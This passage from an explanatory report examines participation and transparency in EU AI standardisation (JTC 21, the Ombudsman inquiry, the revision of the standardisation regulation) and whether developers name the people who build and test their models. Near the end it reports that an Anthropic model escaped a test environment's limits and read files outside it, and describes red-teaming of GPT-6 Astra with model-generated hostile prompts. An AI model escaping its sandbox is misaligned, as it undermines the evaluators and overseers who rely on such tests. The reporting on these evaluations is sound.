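The companies that develop the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission justified this by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to them. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, called this privileged access. They complained that most other participants had to submit their questions through an online tool at large meetings, where there was little chance of real discussion.

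Both positions have some merit. The chairs needed to know whether a proposed test was feasible, and the developers were often the only people who knew. But a company that can explain its difficulties in a small meeting has an advantage over a charity that sends a written comment. Separate meetings do not prove that the companies got what they wanted. Because the drafts were public, anyone could see what changed between them. The third draft, for example, moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that companies had to assess to a list of risks that they should merely consider. Readers could not tell from the drafts who asked for this change, but critics could object to it while the text could still be altered. Outsiders to JTC 21 have no text to object to before the enquiry.

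NIST's method is easier to take part in. For its AI Risk Management Framework, the agency requested information in July 2021, held public workshops, published a concept paper and two drafts, and issued the final text in January 2023. It received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. A university researcher could comment on one section of a draft from home, without being appointed by a national body, paying for travel or attending weekly meetings. However, commenters had no vote, and NIST staff could disregard their comments.

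Open comment periods do not protect a text from political pressure. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. A government agency can consult the public and still take instructions from the administration. A private committee with many national members is harder for any one government to direct.

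NIST has also tried to combine its method with that of the standards committees. Under its "zero drafts" pilot, which began in 2025, its staff gather public comments, write a preliminary text and offer it to a private standards body as a starting point. This lets people without the resources to attend years of meetings influence the first version, which often determines the standard's structure. The standards body then follows its ordinary committee process, in which better-resourced participants can rewrite the text.

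The Frontier Model Forum is much narrower. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Only companies that develop the most capable models can be members. The Forum publishes reports on subjects such as how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. It consults outside experts, but outsiders have no right to see or comment on a draft.

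Members of such a forum can exchange information that they would not share with 300 people, and they know more than almost anyone about how frontier models fail. The forum's papers are not binding, but a description of what leading developers do can become the benchmark for what a regulator may reasonably expect. By then, consumer groups and independent researchers have missed the discussion.

### Whether wider participation slows the work

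The usual objection to widening participation is that a larger and less specialised committee takes longer and writes a worse standard. JTC 21's explanation of its delays gives this objection some support, since it mentioned consensus-building and inexperienced newcomers.

The Commission's 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC less than two years. A European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). EN 18286 acquired legal effect about three years and five months after the request. The committee missed its deadline by a wide margin, but the deadline would have been ambitious for an ordinary committee working on a familiar subject.

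Several of the known delays had little to do with who took part in the drafting. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. Late that year the Commission asked for improvements to the cybersecurity draft, and its drafters began what ETUC called a comprehensive redrafting. Experienced industry experts can make these mistakes as easily as newcomers, because standards that support a law must meet requirements that ordinary industrial standards do not.

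The long argument over ISO/IEC 42001 supports the objection better, because it arose partly from concern for people's rights. But if JTC 21 had adopted the ISO standard, the committee would have finished sooner with a text that the Commission considered unsuitable.

The Commission has complained of a shortage of expertise. At the end of 2025, JTC 21 had more than 300 registered experts, but the group writing the standard on datasets was still appealing for more contributions. More academic computer scientists would have helped. The committee could pay them or give them smaller tasks without excluding anyone.

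The Code of Practice suggests that a process with many participants need not take long. About a thousand people took part, and the chairs finished a little over nine months after the first plenary, two months past the legal deadline. NIST took 18 months to produce its framework. In both cases a small group could read the comments, decide and move on, while JTC 21 has to keep negotiating until sustained opposition ends. The comparison is imperfect, since the Code and the NIST framework are less detailed than a set of harmonised standards. But it suggests that giving people the right to comment adds little time compared with giving them the power to block. Large companies also have that power, and some of Gornet's interviewees accused them of using it.

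### The acceleration measures of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC responded to the delays by narrowing participation at some stages. On 30 September 2025 their technical board stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the working groups had dealt with the comments. In mid-October the board added the small drafting groups and the option of skipping the formal vote, both described earlier.

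The small drafting groups probably affected participation most. Before the decision, a working group could argue over the wording as it developed, but afterwards it would receive a nearly complete text "for information and final comments". Choosing people who were already active was a sensible way to work faster, but it favoured those whose employers gave them time. An expert from a charity who could attend only one meeting a month was unlikely to qualify.

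ETUC reported that some experts in the working groups raised concerns about the decisions. The committee's chair, the working groups' convenors and the project leaders then prepared an implementation plan meant to take those concerns into account. The Commission's representatives supported the board at the Copenhagen plenary in November. ANEC accepted that timely standards were important, but in its position on the EU's standardisation rules it warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness, transparency or quality.

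The committee also adopted a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. These limits could help small organisations, because a company can no longer hold up a paragraph indefinitely by sending people to argue about it, but they could also hurt them, because newcomers have less time to work out what a change means and find allies. To save time, the working group on risk management had already set aside contributions towards a catalogue of risks, which it planned to return to in 2026.

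The results so far are disappointing. The enquiry version of the risk management draft came about five months after the committee had hoped to finish it. The new measures contributed little to EN 18286, the only standard with legal effect. Its working group agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025, the day the board's three-day meeting began, and the draft appears to have gone through a formal vote anyway. The other drafts might have been even later without the measures. But the committee gave up some opportunities to participate in order to save time, and the published dates show little evidence of time saved.

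### The revision of the standardisation regulation

The EU may soon change the rules for all its standards bodies. The Commission announced a revision of Regulation 1025/2012 in January 2025 and consulted the public that autumn. Its stated aims were to make the process faster, respond better to policy needs and include more people, especially from small firms and startups (European Commission, 2025). The Commission published its proposal for a replacement on 6 October 2026.

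The proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The change could matter most at national level, where countries decide how to vote. The current regulation, adopted in 2012, gives national bodies specific duties towards small firms, but ECOS found its treatment of societal groups at national level inconsistent. The effect of a stronger duty would depend on what counts as effective participation and what happens to a body that does not achieve it. The current regulation already requires the European organisations to encourage and facilitate balanced participation, and the disputes over JTC 21 arose under that rule.

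The standards bodies would also have to publish a list of the stakeholders who took part in developing each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026) by ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation that promotes open technologies. The list would make it easier to see who was missing from a committee, though it would not itself bring in anyone new.

Another change would let the Commission send requests to standards bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for open technology, Adach (2026) expects open-source communities to benefit significantly. Many important software standards come from organisations that EU law does not recognise. Some of these let anyone join a mailing list and propose text, while others charge high fees or are run by companies. An AI standard from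 such a body could be written by a wider or a much narrower group than one from JTC 21, depending on the conditions in the final law.

The Commission hopes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. It proposes clearer deadlines and interim documents that companies could use to show compliance until the full standard is finished. These measures could work against the participation duties. If an interim document reaches companies before consumer groups have commented on it, it may be hard to change once companies have built their procedures around it.

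Small firms' representatives were among the first to object to the proposed New Standardisation Regulation. SMEunited, their European association, argued that it risked reducing small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation (EUbusiness, *New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026). In a joint response published on 3 December, SMEunited, SBS and the European Builders Confederation welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation of small firms (SBS, *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026).

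As of early December 2026, the revision is still a proposal, and the Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a text. The Swedish government sent the proposal to interested organisations for comment on 6 November (Regeringskansliet, *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering*, 2026). EU laws of this kind usually take more than a year to negotiate. The AI Act's high-risk requirements start to apply in December 2027, so the new participation rules will probably arrive too late for most of the standards that JTC 21 is writing now.

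## What standards bodies publish: texts, drafts, minutes and names

People who cannot sit on a standards committee may still be able to check its work if the committee publishes enough of it. A company can learn from a finished standard what it has to do, but the standard does not record which requirements the committee considered and dropped, who wanted to drop them, or whom those people worked for.

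### Four things a committee can publish

Suppose an early draft of a standard for hiring software required companies to test whether their systems reject older applicants more often than younger ones, but the final standard does not. Someone with only the final text would not know that the committee had considered this requirement. The drafts would show when the committee removed it. The minutes might give the reason, perhaps that another standard already covered age, and a record of votes would show which countries supported the change. If the minutes also named the expert who proposed the deletion, a list of members and their affiliations would show whether she worked for a company that sells hiring software.

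Different people need different parts of this record. A small firm needs the final text to comply. A charity for older people needs the draft while there is still time to object. A journalist who suspects that a company weakened the standard needs the minutes and the participants' affiliations, which are still useful after the standard comes out.

Before the public enquiry, JTC 21 publishes almost nothing about the content of its drafts. EU law obliges CEN and CENELEC to put a work programme online. In an annex to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the two organisations also listed the committee's website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, and said that these efforts went beyond what was customary for other standards. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), for example, notes that the Commission had reviewed a report on how the AI Act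 standards fit together, and links to some findings of the committee's inclusiveness survey.

Under CEN-CENELEC's internal rules, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work, and minutes and lists of participants go onto the committee's closed online platform. In its January 2025 letter to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission pointed out that anyone interested could register through a national standards body and read them there. But a journalist who registered would have to follow the same rules and could not publish what she read.

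Experts keep some rights over their own contributions, as long as they do not use those contributions in a way that harms CEN-CENELEC's use of the common text. A consumer group could therefore probably publish an amendment it had proposed, but not the committee's response.

### How other bodies compare

Other standards bodies have made very different choices, and two of the most open write standards for the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that carry email and web traffic, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes the standards for web pages. An IETF group is also working on how websites can signal whether AI developers may use their content.

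| | Final text | Drafts | Minutes and votes | People and employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | Sold, but free on request once cited in the Official Journal | Closed until the public enquiry | Closed | Closed |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Mostly sold | Closed until a late draft goes out for comment | Closed | Member countries and committee officers public, experts not |
| IEEE | Mostly sold, though several standards on AI ethics are free | Usually for participants only, with some late drafts on sale | Varies between working groups | Participants and voters named in the standard |
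| IETF | Free | Public from the first version | Minutes and email discussions public | Authors and attendees named, usually with employers |
| W3C | Free | Public | Minutes mostly public, some votes confidential | Participants listed with employers |
| NIST | Free | Public when issued for comment | No committee vote, but comments are public | Authors named on many reports, commenters named |
| Chinese national standards | Mostly free to read online | Public when issued for comment | Generally closed | Drafting organisations and main drafters named in the standard |

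Bodies that give away their finished standards also tend to publish their drafts, while bodies that sell their standards usually keep drafts closed or sell them too. Money probably explains part of the difference. The IETF funds its work largely through sponsorship and meeting fees, so it loses no sales when people read a draft for free, whereas the national bodies behind CEN, CENELEC and ISO rely partly on selling copies.

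Anyone can read an IETF proposal as soon as it is submitted, along with the emails in which other engineers criticise it. Engineers from Google, Cisco and Huawei take part under their own names, so public drafting does not by itself drive companies away from a committee. But IETF standards are voluntary, and a company may be more guarded about a text that could later determine whether its product is legal.

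IEEE working groups require participants to declare their affiliation, which the IEEE defines to include whoever pays for them to take part. A consultant paid by a chip maker to attend must therefore name the chip maker. This rule would have exposed the three consultants in the earlier example, who listed only their consultancy. The finished standard lists the working group's members and the people who voted in its opening pages, without showing how each person voted and often without naming their employers.

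Chinese national standards name the drafting organisations and the main drafters in the foreword, usually in two separate lists, so a reader may have to look up who works for whom. Companies like to advertise that they are listed. But the committees' debates are generally closed, so a reader can learn that a company helped write a standard but not what it asked for. A similar list in European standards would at least give academics some public credit for their work.

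### The argument from EU law

Corporate Europe Observatory argued that JTC 21's secrecy is hard to reconcile with the law. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law, that the law must be accessible to the people it affects, and that the process of writing harmonised standards must therefore be open too. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted the first two claims, but the third is in dispute.

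The first step comes from a dispute about a youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built it on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The builder sued, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret a harmonised standard for this kind of rock. The Court could do that only if the standard was part of EU law.

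In October 2016 the Court held that it was. A private organisation had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and given it legal effects by publishing its reference in the Official Journal. Johansen's *When the technical meets the political* explains that people had until then seen such standards as self-regulation that courts could not review. The judgment did not turn standards into ordinary legislation, though. The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the supplier had broken its contract.

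The second step comes from a case brought by Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, two non-profits that want everyone to be able to read the law for free. They asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on a test for nickel. The Commission refused, and in July 2021 the EU's General Court agreed with it. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because people must be able to find out what the law requires. A parent, for instance, may want to check whether a chemistry set is as safe as it should be.

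The Court did not decide whether a harmonised standard can be copyrighted, and CEN and CENELEC still sell theirs. But the Commission accepts that it must disclose the standards that form part of EU law. At the hearing recorded in EESC's *Expert hearing*, Guillaume Roty, head of the Commission's standards policy unit, summarised the case law by saying that standards should be "public, free, and accessible". According to EUbusiness, the Commission's October 2026 proposal would write this into the standardisation regulation and create online repositories for the texts. Among AI Act standards, the ruling currently covers only EN 18286, the only one the Commission has cited.

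The third step doesn't follow from the first two. A parent can find out what the law requires of a chemistry set without knowing who sat on the committee, so the reason for making the final text free doesn't apply to the minutes. The argument also needs the premise that people are entitled to see how binding rules are made. The EU treaties apply this principle to legislation. The European Parliament meets in public, and so does the Council when it debates and votes on a draft law.

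Whether the principle should extend to standards depends on how much lawmaking the committees do. The Ada Lovelace Institute explains that the EU designed this system to keep political decisions with its own institutions. A committee that specifies how to measure the strength of crushed rock fits that design fairly well, but the AI committee fits it less well. In the letter opening the European Ombudsman's inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Teresa Anjinho wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk AI systems should be designed and used. If a committee decides how much worse a hiring system may perform for one group of applicants than for another, it is making a decision that people would normally expect a legislature to make.

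### The Commission's objections

The European Commission's main legal reply was that a harmonised standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so drafts, minutes, agendas and experts' contributions are not part of EU law. It concluded that the 2024 ruling could not create an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

This is a reasonable reading of the ruling, but a weak reason for secrecy. Bills have no legal effect either, and parliaments publish them so that people can object before the bills become law. There could also be a public interest in disclosure on grounds that the Court did not consider in 2024. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had ruled only on finished and approved standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

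The Commission also argued that it had to refuse access because disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. This objection is strongest for late drafts, because a company might use a free draft that is almost identical to the final standard instead of buying a copy, and some drafts reproduce ISO texts that are sold worldwide. The objection is much weaker when the finished standard will be free on request anyway. It is weaker still for minutes and membership lists, which nobody would use as a substitute for the standard.

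The Commission's reply was not quite consistent on this point. It stated that disclosing preparatory content "would harm" the organisations' commercial interests. But a few pages later, it wrote that if they had to publish their membership and documents, the effect on their business model "would have to be assessed".

Finally, the Commission pointed to two existing safeguards, the public enquiry and the formal objection procedure. Both give the public some protection, but the enquiry comes after the committee has made most of its choices, and commenters see the text without the arguments behind it. Individuals and charities cannot object formally themselves and have to persuade a government or the European Parliament to do so.

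Parliamentary lawmaking may be too demanding a comparison for a technical committee. The committees of national officials that vote on the Commission's implementing rules are a closer comparison, because the Court described the standard in *James Elliott* as a measure that implements EU law. A 2011 regulation requires the Commission to keep a public register of these committees' agendas, summary records and voting results, and of the authorities and organisations the national representatives belong to. Under the same rules, JTC 21 would publish what it discussed, the results of its votes and its experts' employers, but it would not have to publish a transcript or personal names.

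The three-step argument is therefore unproven as a claim about existing law. It is a fairly strong argument for changing the rules for standards that settle questions about people's rights, but a weaker one for most other standards. The consumer organisation BEUC counted more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), and few people would read the minutes behind most of them. BEUC singled out AI as a newer kind of risk that the system was poorly equipped to handle.

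### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 12 May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that drafts the risk management and quality management standards. It also sent a research paper by an outside lawyer arguing that standard-setting must respect the rule of law. On 16 July, before the Commission had answered the request for documents, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman.

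The complaint was about the Commission, because the Ombudsman cannot investigate private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the Commission was central to the process and so had a duty to ensure it was open and democratic. The group wanted published affiliations, open records and a better balance of interests, and it wanted consultants to declare their interests and name their clients.

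Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. She sent the Commission 13 questions about how it monitored the committee, how transparent the process was and who took part. In January 2025 the Commission had written that it was not responsible for the content that CEN and CENELEC produced "or the way in which they produce it". Anjinho's first question was how the Commission could reconcile this with *James Elliott*, in which the Court had relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. She also asked to inspect several documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their names and affiliations.

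The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, four weeks after the deadline, in a document signed by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. It now accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting of a standard, but still maintained that it could not interfere with technical content as long as the process and the text complied with EU law. It said that since 2016 it had introduced a new template for its requests and guidance for the officials who check finished standards, and had moved its citations from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section.

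The reply explained that officials would check the AI standards against a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN-CENELEC for its outside consultants. Among other things, the checklist covers whether a requirement leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether someone else could reproduce a test, and whether the standard wrongly tries to interpret the law. For example, a standard that told companies to test for bias "where appropriate" might fail because two companies could follow it and do entirely different things.

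On the missing documents, the Commission repeated that the department responsible had not held any information about JTC 21's membership or ongoing work when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for it. The EU's law on access to documents covers only documents that an institution has drawn up or received and has in its possession. The Commission does not consider itself to hold the minutes of the committee's meetings, but some of its officials can read them. It disclosed in a footnote that five officials from one unit of its AI Office, and a few other staff, could log in to the committee's folders. According to the Commission's January 2025 letter, those folders contain the minutes of each meeting, with the participants.

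A court might agree with the Commission that reading a document on someone else's server is different from possessing it. Corporate Europe Observatory did not test this argument, because it never asked the Commission to review the refusal. Access to the platform would not have revealed the experts' employers anyway.

On 30 April 2026 Anjinho thanked the Commission for its detailed reply and for the documents it had supplied, some of which came from the standards organisations. She thought important issues remained, especially transparency. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness while a standard was being written. She also wanted to know how it would handle requests for documents about the process.

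Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more open. Her summary of the decision mentions "a series of suggestions" but does not list them. Two days later, she announced the outcome as a request for more transparency.

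The Ombudsman found that the Commission had not broken the principles of good administration, and the Ombudsman's suggestions to the Commission are not binding. Corporate Europe Observatory did persuade the Ombudsman that JTC 21's secrecy deserved attention, but the decision did not make any of the committee's files public.

The Commission has some means of persuasion because it decides what to put in its requests for standards. The AI request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report on participation every six months. A future request could also ask them to publish agendas and affiliations, although they are free to decline it. The Commission could itself publish the six-monthly reports it receives. Under the 2012 regulation, it can also ask the standards bodies to send it any draft, which would make it harder for the Commission to say that it holds nothing.

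### The rule against identifying participants

JTC 21's members hear CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct at the start of each meeting. Under the code, participants may use information they have received but must reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" without their consent, unless the information is in the official minutes. This resembles the Chatham House Rule, which many think tanks and diplomats use.

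Under the code, the academic who watched seven colleagues from one company object to a proposal could describe the incident to a researcher but could not name the company. People outside the committee therefore cannot ask the company for its version or check whether the same thing happened elsewhere. The rule protects individual engineers from unfair criticism, but it also protects an employer that uses several national seats to promote its position.

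The rule restricts what participants may reveal about one another, so an expert can still tell the public whom she works for. It also allows disclosure with consent, so its wording does not prevent CEN and CENELEC from asking JTC 21's experts for their employers when they register and publishing the answers of those who agree. In January 2025 the Commission gave two other reasons for keeping the lists from the public: copyright and the protection of personal data. Copyright is a poor reason to withhold a list of employers, but protecting personal data is a more serious one, at least for the experts' names.

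Even the other members now lack this information, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Someone who wants to know whether three supporters of an amendment work for the same firm has to ask them or search online. IEEE participants learn more about each other, and this gap could be fixed without making the membership public.

### Borrowing the rules for Commission expert groups

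Corporate Europe Observatory proposed rules similar to those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. A public register lists these groups and their members. The Commission also publishes their agendas and minutes, with exceptions for confidential matters.

The Commission's main objection was that the rules on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies. It wrote that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict. An engineer whose employer sells AI systems could not honestly declare this, since the standard will affect her employer's costs.

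That would be a good reason to reject a ban on conflicted experts, but Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for experts to make their interests public, not for a ban. A city councillor who owns a shop may have to leave the room when the council votes on her street, but a witness from the retailers' association can speak as long as everyone knows whom she represents. Experts in JTC 21 could likewise declare that they work for Microsoft, or that Microsoft pays them as consultants, and continue drafting.

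Under the expert-group rules, people whom the Commission appoints in a personal capacity must be independent and submit declarations of interests. Companies, trade associations, trade unions and charities can also join openly as representatives of their interests. The Commission's objection therefore applies only to members appointed in a personal capacity. If JTC 21 treated its experts as representatives, it could publish their affiliations without excluding anybody.

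The Commission had a better point when it said that the two kinds of group do different work. An expert group gives advice that the Commission can ignore. A standards committee has to reach consensus on a detailed text over several years, mostly with unpaid experts whose employers or other funders cover their time. Strict rules on balanced membership could leave seats empty if too few charities had someone to send. That is a reason to be careful with quotas, but it has little bearing on whether people who already attend should state who pays them.

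Some companies might still leave if their participation became public. They may not want competitors to learn which regulations worry them, or journalists to call their engineers. But their competitors are often already on the same committee, and many experts mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn. The experience of the IETF and W3C also suggests that most large technology companies would stay, since they have a strong interest in a standard that may determine how they comply with the law.

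The Commission has since moved closer to the complainant's position. Its October 2026 proposal would require stakeholder lists, and ΕΕΛΛΑΚ reported that these would also cover standardisation documents other than standards, and any new organisations that the Commission brings into the system. The lists would address much of the complaint if "stakeholder" in practice means employers and clients, but would give the public almost no new information if it means national bodies.

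### Whether confidentiality makes experts more candid

The best argument for closed meetings is that people speak more freely in them. An engineer may admit that her company's system often fails a proposed test, which helps the committee write a better one. She may suggest an idea that turns out to be bad, or accept a compromise that her employer did not want. If a newspaper could quote her by name, she might instead read out a statement from her company's legal department.

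However, confidentiality does little to protect an engineer who fears her manager or a competitor, because the rules keep out only the public. JTC 21's experts include employees of competing firms, some have colleagues from their own company in the same working group, and all of them can see who attended. The rules do protect her from journalists, campaigners and customers, which may matter more for controversial subjects such as police use of facial recognition.

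Some of the best evidence on this question comes from central banking. In 1993 members of the committee that sets US interest rates learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after the change in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). Less experienced members prepared more thoroughly, raising more topics and citing more numbers, but they also became more inclined to conform. The benefit of better preparation seemed to outweigh the harm from conformity.

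The study supports the worry about candour but does not show that secrecy produces better decisions. The Fed also publishes what each member said almost word for word, which is much more intrusive than anything proposed for JTC 21. The committee members were senior public officials with staff to help them prepare, whereas a charity volunteer, who already struggles to read all the documents, might talk less.

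EU judges have been sceptical of general claims that disclosure harms candour. In 2008 the campaign group Access Info Europe asked the Council for a document about a draft law, and the Council released it after removing the names of the governments behind each proposal. The Council argued that naming them would leave them less room to change their positions during negotiations. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled against the Council because it had not shown that disclosure would seriously harm its decision-making. The judgment does not settle the matter for standards committees, since private experts do not answer to voters as governments do. But it does suggest that CEN and CENELEC should give specific reasons for keeping a record closed.

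Publishing some kinds of record discourages candour much more than publishing others. A list of employers doesn't reveal what anyone said in a meeting. A draft shows what the group is considering, but not who suggested it. Summary minutes can give the arguments for and against a clause without naming the speakers, though people may guess who they were if the group is small. Only attributed minutes directly expose an individual's remarks, and a committee could withhold the names or delay publication until the standard is finished. JTC 21 could therefore publish its members' affiliations, its drafts and its summary minutes while letting members keep most of their current freedom to speak openly.

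## Publishing who built and who tested a model

AI companies, like standards committees, must decide how much to tell the public about who does their work. The case for naming a model's builders is accountability, and the case for naming its evaluators is that the public can then check whether they were independent. A test result means little if the tester had a reason to please the developer.

### Model cards and datasheets

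The practice of using a standard form to state who made an AI system comes from two proposals by overlapping groups of researchers. Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and test results. Their datasheet includes questions about who created a dataset, on whose behalf and with whose money, who collected the data (for example, students or crowdworkers), and how much the collectors were paid.

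Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, proposed a similar document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The card begins with the person or organisation that developed the model, partly so that readers can spot possible conflicts of interest. If a company that sells face recognition to the police reports that its own model is accurate, a reader may want to see an independent test as well.

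An organisation's name is usually enough for this purpose. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019) includes two sample cards that name no individuals. One credits a smile detector to researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, and the other credits a toxic-comment classifier to Jigsaw, a Google unit.

### What developers publish

The safety documents that AI companies release with their models, usually called system cards, developed from model cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, runs to more than 200 pages. Only the company's name appears on the cover, and the table of contents lists no section on authors or contributors. The introduction identifies Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of the company's models in the European Economic Area. It also mentions crowd workers whom Anthropic finds through outside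 platforms to compare the model's answers, evaluate its safety and try to make it misbehave.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a publication date and a log of later changes, but no list of authors. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave more detail, grouping more than 200 contributors by their work, such as pretraining or evaluation, and identifying the leads of many teams. In that report, OpenAI also thanked the outside experts who had attacked the model before release, and said that taking part did not mean they endorsed its plans to deploy the model.

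Google and the leading Chinese developers have continued to publish long author lists. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 names. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, from December 2024, sorts about 200 people into research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance, and puts an asterisk beside the names of those who have left. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 also marks former staff in its alphabetical list. DeepSeek's list is unusual in naming data annotators, whom American companies rarely credit individually.

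The difference arises partly because technical reports are research papers that follow the customs of academic publishing, while system cards are safety documents for customers, regulators and the public. Companies may also leave names out because they worry about recruiters and spies.

A long author list does not make a developer more open about safety. DeepSeek named its annotators, but its V3 report contains almost nothing about tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's card describes such tests at length, including unfavourable results, although it has no author list.

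### Whether naming builders makes anyone accountable

People may take more care if others can connect them with the result. A published list of builders can have this effect only if a particular person made the choice that mattered, that person was free to choose differently, and readers can tell from the list who it was.

Suppose a new model gives someone usable advice on making a poison, and the developer had skipped a filter on chemistry data to save two weeks. A list of 3,000 names would not show who skipped it. A list sorted by team might narrow the search to 40 people, but the instruction may have come from a manager outside that team who wanted to launch on time. Publishing it would then cast suspicion on 40 people and could miss the person who made the decision.

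An internal record of the decision and the reasons for it would be far more useful to an investigator. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI development with nuclear power, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity, and recommends that companies document which risks they accepted and why. Aviation rules already require software developers to keep documentation that lets the authorities trace and audit their work, and this system does not depend on passengers knowing who wrote the software.

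The legal consequences also fall mainly on companies. The AI Act places its duties on the provider, so a regulator would learn more about legal responsibility from Anthropic's line about its Irish subsidiary than from a list of engineers. Kierans and colleagues point out that courts in the United States judge negligence by what a reasonable company would do. Those courts may therefore give weight to a voluntary text such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Someone harmed by a model would normally sue the company, and could ask for the names of relevant employees during the case.

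A list of names is most useful for giving credit. An annotator can show it to her next employer, and the public can see that the work involved more people than the famous researchers. It also helps readers judge expertise a little, because they can look up whether anyone listed knows virology, though they cannot tell whether that person worked on the virology tests. It adds little to what readers know about the builders' interests, since nearly all builders draw a salary from the developer and many own shares in it.

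Names are weak evidence of responsibility, even on projects much smaller than building a model. According to a note in Brundage (2026), a paper on auditing frontier AI companies, each listed author contributed writing, research or review to at least one section, but those other than the corresponding author do not necessarily endorse all its claims. Authorship of a paper therefore does not show that someone agrees with it, and authorship of a model is even weaker evidence that someone agreed with a particular safety decision.

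A short list of team leads would do more for accountability than a list of every contributor. A journalist or regulator could see who was in charge of, say, the training data, and the list would expose a few senior people instead of thousands of junior ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 report came fairly close to this. But a team lead may have had no say in the launch, so such a list would not replace the names of the officers who approved the launch.

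### When AI does the building and testing

AI-written code makes it even harder to connect people with particular choices. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. An engineer might ask Claude for a program that filters training data, skim the result and approve it. The company's records would then list her as the submitter, although she might not be able to explain much of the code.

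Naming Claude as a contributor would be accurate but would not make anyone accountable, because a model cannot pay damages or lose a professional licence. People still choose what to ask the model for and how carefully to check its work, so a useful record would show which model wrote a change, who requested it and what checks that person ran. Thousands of such records would be of little use to the public, but an investigator could ask for the few relevant ones.

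AI systems also do much of the testing. OpenAI tested whether a fixed set of hostile prompts could get GPT-6 Astra to give dangerous help, and it used other AI models, such as GPT-Red, to write the prompts. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This matters because a model may resist familiar attacks but fail against new ones. Readers need to know where the prompts came from to interpret the results, and they could not learn this from the names of the staff who ran the tests.

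### What readers need to know about evaluators

To judge a test of a dangerous model, a reader needs to know who ran it, who paid for it, what access the testers had and who could change their findings.

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. It also hired or invited outside evaluators and used their results in its launch decisions. Its summary names METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and reports that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. The summary does not name the "partner" that discovered that the model had escaped the limits of a test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. When a company names an outside evaluator, a journalist can ask the evaluator whether it agrees with the company's rating.

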